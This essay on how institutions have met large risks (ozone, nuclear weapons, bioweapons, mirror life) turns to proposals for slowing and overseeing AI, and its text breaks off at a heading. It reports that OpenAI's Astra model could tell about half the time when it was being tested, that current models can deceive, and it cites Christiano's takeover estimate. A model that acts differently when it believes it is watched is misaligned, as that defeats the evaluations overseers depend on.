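Smallpox was an unusually easy target for eradication. It had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it developed a recognisable rash, and one dose of vaccine gave years of protection. Rival governments also wanted it eradicated. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses, and the United States paid for much of the work in West Africa. But the virus survived in laboratory freezers. In 1978 it infected and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England.

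Protecting the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, was harder because companies profited from the chemicals that damaged it. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. The US banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and world production recovered. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. On September 16, 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve CFC production. Later amendments ended production, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to alternatives.

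A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion by 2060 and bring about twice that in benefits, not counting the lives saved. In 2022 a scientific panel convened by the UN expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018, however, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the results became public. The treaty worked despite imperfect compliance, largely because anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air.

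Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people expected. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations. In 2026 there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after scientists on the American bomb project had warned of an arms race. It bars all but five states from having the weapons, and international inspectors check the civilian nuclear plants of the rest.

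It's hard to tell how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and his figure may have been too high. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counts roughly 30 countries that at least explored the idea of a bomb, and those that gave it up did so for different reasons. Sweden came to doubt that a bomb would make it safer. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy pressure from the United States, which protected both. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The difficulty of making bomb material also helped, since the plants that produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium are expensive, slow to build and often possible to detect.

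Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, but the existing danger remains. The nuclear states still hold about 12,000 warheads, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin announced an agreement on nuclear risks but remained divided over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). It is too early to know what the agreement will change.

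### Failures and a false alarm

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect a suspect laboratory. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and signed it, then set up a civilian front organisation, Biopreparat, the following year to expand its secret weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. At least 66 people died, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected the truth within a year, but a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

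The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues confirmed that the laboratory was the source in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) by mapping the victims, most of whom had been in a narrow strip downwind of it. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on agents including smallpox while Soviet vaccine was helping to eradicate the disease. More analysis would probably have helped little without access to the laboratories.

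Greenhouse gas emissions are a different kind of failure, because nobody hid them. In 1965 a scientific panel told President Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, which is close to later estimates. Governments signed their first climate convention in 1992, but annual emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2024, according to the Global Carbon Project. Fossil fuels supply roughly four fifths of the world's energy, so they are harder to replace than CFCs, which came from a small industry that could sell substitutes.

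Climate policy has still helped lower projected warming. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, down from between 3 and 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement ten years earlier. Much of the improvement comes from cheap solar and wind power, which governments subsidised when it was expensive. Governments were slow to restrict fossil fuels but did better at speeding up the development of alternatives.

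On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, displayed a large Soviet missile strike because test data had entered the live system. Fighter planes took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert. The US General Accounting Office later examined the incident in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD moved its testing to a separate site to prevent the error from recurring, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar produced two more false alarms in four days. Although fixing the first fault did not prevent the second, officers had independent sensors and a few minutes to check them.

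### Mirror life

In most of these cases, people responded to harm that had begun or to a weapon that already existed. No one has created mirror life, so the response to it tests whether institutions can act on a prediction alone.

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution cannot produce one because it works in small steps and would have to flip all the molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually make one. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned against doing so.

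The scientists argued that a mirror bacterium could probably find food, because some ordinary bacteria can live entirely on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are common in nature and inside animals. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and experiments have shown that the body struggles to cut up mirror proteins, a step that normally precedes a full antibody response. Bacteria regularly get in through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy animal's immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply. Outdoors, they would also resist the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and probably many of the microbes that eat them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

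The scientists had little confidence that drugs or built-in safeguards would protect against mirror bacteria. Doctors might find drugs that worked, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. A laboratory could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and other scientists could deliberately remove it. The benefits look small because chemists can already make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living cell.

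The warning carried weight partly because of who gave it. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the 38 signatories worked in nine countries. Most had started out sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. One signatory, George Church, had promoted mirror life in *Regenesis*, a book he wrote with Ed Regis. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the book presented mirror life as a self-contained system that would not interfere with other life. The US National Science Foundation had funded work towards mirror cells as recently as 2019. The warning came rather late, after years of enthusiasm, but at least a decade before anyone was likely to create a mirror cell.

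Some researchers considered alarms and moratoriums premature while nobody had shown that mirror life was feasible or dangerous, according to a Congressional Research Service (2025) briefing for the US Congress. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that the immune system has some defence. An experimental vaccine produced antibodies against the coating of anthrax bacteria, which consists of right-handed amino acids, although the more powerful form of antibody response probably would not work. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Scientists can reduce the uncertainty without building a mirror organism. *Microbial Primer* suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which presents the same mismatch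 in reverse.

Institutions began to respond within weeks. The British government held an expert meeting in January 2025, and its published note, *Mirror life*, distinguished work on mirror molecules from work on anything that could reproduce. The Institut Pasteur, the US National Academies and others also held meetings, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Several American funders, including the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy according to ECOticias, said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. WHO published its advice in February 2026. A month later, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called in *Mirror Life* for a dedicated global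 forum to agree on red lines.

The strongest government measure so far is a policy on high-risk biological research that the United States Government (2026) issued on July 20, 2026. A footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms among the experiments that federal money may not support. Researchers who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. However, the policy has large gaps. It cannot stop a laboratory that takes no federal money from doing this work, and it acknowledges that ending all such research would require legislation. Agencies also have until January 2027 to write their detailed rules. The policy generally permits purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, even though better AI design tools could remove some of the technical obstacles that now provide protection.

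No government had banned mirror-life research by law as of September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter control of dangerous research, said the policy could turn out both too loose and too strict. Forty projects that the US government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Society would lose little by forgoing mirror-life research, but it can lose a good deal under a broad policy that also restricts other work.

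There is also disagreement over how much to forbid. University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a survey of professionals in which 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation, but only 27% wanted to ban research aimed at mirror organisms now, while 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation, argued for a few narrow red lines rather than a sweeping framework. According to WHO, some scientists would draw such a line at the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins.

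RAND, an American research institute, thinks the usual practice of adjusting rules as evidence comes in would fail for mirror life, because there would be few early signs of danger and it might already be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeded. Its strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommends open scientific cooperation with China above all. But the American funding policy bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", which according to Huxiu include China. This makes the cooperation RAND wants harder to arrange, though the US can still cooperate in other ways.

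A major government imposed a funding ban 19 months after the warning about mirror bacteria, which is fast compared with 13 years for CFCs, and people acted without any visible harm to prompt them. Yet the scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is now trying to build mirror bacteria, so institutions have mostly restrained people who had already decided to stop. Restraint will be harder if the work becomes cheap enough for many more laboratories, as the UN advisers expect it could.

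### Do the same conditions hold for pathogens and AI?

The successes shared several conditions. Few organisations could produce CFCs or bomb material. Smallpox scars, the ozone hole and the ruins of Hiroshima made the harm visible. Refrigerator makers had other gases to switch to, and several countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons instead of their own. The dangers developed slowly enough for negotiation or a vaccination campaign to catch up. There are too few cases to tell which conditions are necessary, but the contrast between CFCs and fossil fuels suggests that a cheap substitute matters a great deal.

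Engineered pathogens meet few of these conditions. Many laboratories can alter a virus, but far fewer companies sell the synthetic DNA that such work often requires, so governments can control access through those companies. The origin of an outbreak may be hard to establish, and scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Legitimate researchers can often choose a safer experiment, but someone who wants to cause an epidemic has no interest in a safer substitute. A respiratory virus can reach most of the world within about three months, whereas even the COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, took most of a year.

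AI is more like nuclear weapons in one respect, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on expensive chips from very few suppliers. But a finished model is a file that people can copy in hours, unlike plutonium. The attack on Hugging Face showed one kind of harm, though a small, survivable incident might not precede the loss of control over a much stronger system. Narrow tools could replace general models for some purposes. For the rest, AI resembles fossil fuels, because companies and governments want it for so many things that restraint would mean giving up a lot.

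AI is also developing much faster than CFCs or fossil fuels did. At the faster doubling time given earlier, the tasks AI can complete would become 27 times longer in the 19 months between the mirror-life warning and the American funding ban. Institutions might still act quickly if they can work through a few companies, as they did with the makers of CFCs, but they would need to do so before the capability spreads much further.

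### What does survival prove?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but that 81-year record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% every year, independent of other years, there would still be about a 44% chance (0.99^81) of getting through 81 years without one. At 0.1% a year the chance is 92%, and at 5% it is under 2%.

The record makes very high risks unlikely. If the risk of war were constant at about 3.6% a year, there would be only a 5% chance of so long a peace, so by the usual statistical standard the record counts against any higher risk. But it is only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1% over one of 1%, because so long a peace is only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1945 should now put about 68% on the lower one. Over the next century, the chance of war would be about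 63% at the higher risk and 10% at the lower.

A further difficulty is that only survivors can look back. No one can find a catastrophe that killed everyone in their own past, however great the danger was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this leads people to underestimate such risks. Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). To see why the question is difficult, imagine a thousand planets with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and a thousand with a risk of 1%. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer planets and 443 of the more dangerous ones would still have inhabitants. A survivor who did not know which kind of planet they lived on could still reasonably bet on the safer kind, by about two to one. Survival is therefore some evidence of lower risk, but no stronger than the earlier calculation allowed.

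The selection effect is also weaker for nuclear war than for extinction, since most nuclear wars would probably leave people alive to record them. Near misses also help in estimating the risk, because people survive to count them, but they are hard to interpret. The 1979 alarm could be evidence that the safeguards worked, since officers found the error in minutes, or that something like a clerical error brought the world close to disaster. The right interpretation depends on how many further checks stood between the alarm and a launch, and whether they would have worked during a crisis.

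Defenders of institutions reply, with good reason, that successful prevention leaves few traces. An accident that a safety rule prevents does not make the news, and a government that drops a secret weapons project has no reason to announce it. Historians can sometimes identify a success by comparing countries. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the US. If every country had refused it, she might have looked like an official who kept a useful medicine from patients. Researchers can also use models to estimate what a policy prevented. Newman, Oman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that without controls on CFCs, two thirds of the world's ozone would have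 disappeared by 2065.

Failures can stay hidden too, as the Soviet weapons programme did for most of its existence, so the unknown cases are not all successes. The earlier institutions act against a danger, the harder it is to show that they prevented it. If nobody has built a mirror bacterium by 2040, it may be impossible to tell whether the 2024 warning prevented it or the task was too difficult.

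## Can institutions do better without advanced AI?

Frances Kelsey had to work around the law to keep thalidomide off the American market. A new drug could then go on sale automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration objected within 60 days, so she kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the clock. Since 1962, the law has required companies to wait for the agency's approval. Congress gave officials no new technology, but its reform meant that delay kept a doubtful drug off the market instead of letting it through. Several proposals for AI rely on the same idea.

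### Rules that act without deliberation

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by two US regulators, traced the start to a fund that was using a computer program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. High-speed trading programs then passed the contracts back and forth. Prices were moving too fast for any official to intervene, but the futures exchange had a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too sharply. It stopped trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares had no such protection, and a few sold for one cent or for $100,000.

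American exchanges now halt trading in individual shares, and they stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. That happened on four days in March 2020. China tried a similar rule in January 2016, which paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Traders hurried to sell before the market shut, which pushed prices towards the limit. The rule closed the market twice within four days, and regulators abandoned it.

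Circuit breakers suit stock exchanges because an exchange records every price as it changes and a short halt does little harm. AI has no measure as clear as a share price. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before a model crossed each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its behaviour reliably.

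OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold.

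Legislators can also set defaults that take effect if an agency misses a deadline, and Kornbluh wants any AI law to include them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned burying untreated waste from certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. Industry therefore had a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency finished the last set in May 1990, the month they were due.

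Automatic rules last only as long as people leave them in place. In 2011 Congress scheduled budget cuts so crude that both parties were supposed to prefer a compromise. They failed to reach one, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress softened them before the end of that year. Similarly, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed the company since 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

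### Better forecasts

Someone still has to foresee a danger before anyone can write a rule for it. The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency serving American intelligence. Five research teams estimated probabilities for about 500 questions about world affairs, most of which had an answer within a year. One team, the Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned whether they received about an hour of training in probability and whether they worked in groups or alone.

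The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happened, a forecast of 80% would score 0.04 and a forecast of 30% would score 0.49. Training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and groups did better than individuals. The project then put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers together as "superforecasters". They stayed ahead in later years, whereas people who had only been lucky would have fallen back towards the average. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

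This skill may not extend to the dangers that matter most here. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Rare events are also a poor test of forecasters. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says 0.1% has an expected score of 0.00998. The second has understated the danger tenfold, but the scores differ by less than 1%, so telling the two forecasters apart would take an impractical number of questions.

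In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, the median expert put it at 6%, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Governments could run more tournaments cheaply, with or without AI forecasters, but should expect them to help most with questions that resolve within about a year.

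### Resilience and liability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions have more time than measurements of AI's progress suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from spreading those products through the economy. Products spread slowly because workers have to retrain, firms have to reorganise, and regulators are strictest where mistakes are most dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign whole plants around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive over decades too, even if its test scores rise much faster.

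Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from failures nobody predicted, rather than keeping powerful models in a few hands. For example, governments could require companies to report incidents and strengthen defences where attackers strike. These measures also help against human attackers, so they would be useful even if AI advances less than expected. They also worry that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because one flaw could then affect everyone.

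Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with some of their opponents, including Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree mainly about when, or whether, someone will build one.

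The argument from slow adoption doesn't cover systems that do harm before anyone adopts them, as events in 2026 showed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. AI companies also start using their own models immediately, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to that. Criminals don't wait for regulators either. The newsletter Big Technology reported that security workers called October "Black October" because AI was exposing software flaws faster than many of them could make fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable looks more plausible for hospitals and schools than for AI laboratories or organised crime.

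Liability can also reduce harm without anyone having to predict it, because a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Kornbluh describes a bill by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries. But no company can pay more than it is worth. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If one of its models did $15 trillion of damage, victims could recover at most about a tenth, so the company would have little financial reason to prevent the rest. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, proposed in 2024 that courts compensate by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

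### Proposals to slow AI

Better forecasting and stronger defences take years to build, so some people want to slow AI down in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares would go furthest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose an international treaty that bans owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 outside facilities monitored by inspectors. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient ways to train AI. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and ignored warnings, the treaty's members would have to be willing to destroy it, even at the risk of war.

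Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Eight typical 2024 chips would need about ten years to do that many. GPT-4, from 2023, took roughly 20 times as many, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. A fixed cap would allow more capable models over time, because the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, by another Epoch estimate. At that rate, a model trained at the cap three years from now would match one trained today with 23 times as much computation, which is roughly the amount GPT-4 took. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips, although inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect new ideas.

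Paul Christiano wants to slow AI development now so that it will be possible to stop it later. He co-invented a technique for training chatbots on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks only for himself. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that if companies built AI as fast as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He calls his estimate subjective because no quantitative model or comparable past event supports any particular number.

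Suppose a company discovers it has built a dangerous model and wants to hold it back for a year. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Christiano says there is a good chance that the model, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. He also doubts that present risk assessment would notice the danger in time. The delay might then only let someone less careful take the lead. He would therefore slow down first and use the time to improve security and oversight.

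Recent break-ins support his view of security. Kornbluh cites a security firm that says its AI agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours, and prosecutors who say an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room. Christiano also does not expect technical limits to slow AI in time. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years.

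*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a milder slowdown. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

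In November Amodei added proposals for legislation that would let regulators block models whose safeguards lagged behind their abilities, and would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor (La Nación, *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he wants its benefits, believes companies can build it safely and fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or say whether he would support a pause that every country joined. Amodei also has a commercial interest in rules that bind his competitors, though the same rules would bind Anthropic.

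| Proposal | What it would restrict | Until when | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All work towards superintelligence | Possibly for decades | An alliance of states, by force if necessary |
| Christiano | Progress in the most advanced AI | Until security and oversight make a later stop workable | Companies at first, then states |
| Amodei | Models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | Until the safeguards catch up | Regulators |
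| OpenAI | Models about to cross an agreed threshold | Until the developer shows adequate safeguards | Left open |

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did stop some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Rodriguez reports that safety testers then found that Astra, the new model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test was weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

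OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom reports that the company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of its next model's main training from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, and says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop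 the next, though smaller research projects are continuing (Sambad English, *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*).

A six-week delay is short, even in this industry. At the four-month doubling time given earlier, a company that stopped making any progress for six weeks would have AI that can do tasks about a fifth shorter than it otherwise could. The actual loss should be smaller because Anthropic's other research continues. Gaining the year or two that Amodei hopes for would take nine to 17 such delays. Investors were not alarmed, and ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

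The year's joint commitments have been weaker than these individual ones. The White House accord of September 29 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. Kornbluh points out that the industry has made similar promises since a summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, which is some evidence that companies will copy each other's good practices. But according to thezvi, neither has given the evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

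The pauses are good evidence that executives can stop expensive work at short notice and will make some sacrifices for safety. But each company acted alone and could start again whenever it chose, so the pauses tell us little about whether people can slow a race between companies. A company that holds back for longer risks losing customers and researchers to its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to go slower. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits is meant to solve this problem, but InfoCom notes that it leaves open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do.

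American voters would probably support stricter rules. In polling that 80,000 Hours cites, 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Members of Congress have proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and a framework that would give agencies six months to write safety standards. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted to override a presidential veto, they could need as many as 40 Republicans in the House and would need 11 in the Senate.

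### Could a longer pause hold?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider what it would take to ban dangerous AI for thousands of years. People would first have to agree that the threat is real. Countries and companies would then have to resist strong incentives to continue developing it, and each would have to trust the others to do the same. The line between permitted and forbidden systems would also be unclear. A pause of a year or two could work with less agreement, but it would still need inspectors.

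Cappelen and colleagues see promise in monitoring the special chips that large models require. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The owner would keep records of the training, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. If a secret project used 1% of a country's registered chips, inspectors who checked 500 at random would have a better than 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the project's chips. They would miss a project that used only unregistered chips, so they would also have to track chips from the factory onwards.

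Rivals have paused a weapons race before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union broke it. In 1963 all three signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Software leaves no fallout to detect, so an AI treaty would depend much more on access to data centres. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help build trust but doesn't restrict either country.

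Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's pause by the Americans alone could use up their whole lead. Thezvi thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up by their own efforts and should worry more about theft, which could erase the lead at once. Critics of pauses add that a company could spend a pause buying chips and collecting ideas, then advance suddenly when it ended. Limiting chip production would reduce that danger but be harder to negotiate.

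A pause would also lead to more deaths if it delayed medical discoveries. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The number of deaths depends on how much faster medicine would advance with stronger models. Rodriguez notes that companies could stop developing more powerful models while everyone kept using the present ones, which scientists have barely begun to exploit.

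### Human enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that a long pause would allow time to make people more intelligent. Existing drugs help only slightly. In a 2020 meta-analysis of healthy adults, Roberts and colleagues found that the stimulants modafinil and methylphenidate improved scores on mental tests by 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations, respectively. Brain implants have helped paralysed patients control computers but haven't made healthy people more intelligent.

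Genetic selection could eventually do more. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can test several embryos and implant the one with the highest genetic score for a trait. The best of ten will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is 1.54 times the standard deviation in IQ that the test can predict. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the genetic scores then available would yield only about 2.5 points. Repeating selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory might produce much larger gains, but nobody can yet do this with human cells. Selecting for one trait may also raise the risk of some disorders, because many genes affect more than one trait.

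Cleaning up the environment can raise intelligence by a similar amount. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered Americans' IQs by an average of 2.6 points. Removing lead requires only ordinary regulation, and it benefits every child who would otherwise have been exposed.

The benefits of either approach would take decades to reach the people who make decisions. A child conceived in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, and genetic methods that need another ten years of research would push that date into the 2060s. Enhancement could therefore help with superintelligence only if a ban held that long, and the governments maintaining it would consist almost entirely of unenhanced people.

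## Can AI help people foresee dangers and agree on a response?

Enhanced children would take office too late for most of the decisions in dispute, but AI tools could help the people who hold office now. In Forethought's proposal, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt call for people to build such tools early instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Some tools would improve foresight, some would help rivals agree, and others would target specific dangers, for example by automating research into AI safety.

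Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's case depends on timing. If AI will be able to help design a new pathogen 24 months from now, and a system that can detect such pathogens will be ready in 27, speeding up the detector by four months would close the gap. It would matter little if the detector were ten years behind. They expect companies to build the most profitable tools soon anyway, so extra effort might bring those forward by only weeks or months, but it could bring forward tools with few paying customers by years. A charity that wants better treaty monitoring can collect training data, write tests for developers to aim at and design the software that inspectors would use, all without needing anyone's permission. However, data and methods for a protective tool may also speed up AI in general.

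Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar programme in 2023 and called it "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He pays more attention to who controls the tools. He prefers defences that work without a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air and strong encryption, because whoever ran a single protective system could use it to dominate everyone else.

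### How good are AI forecasters?

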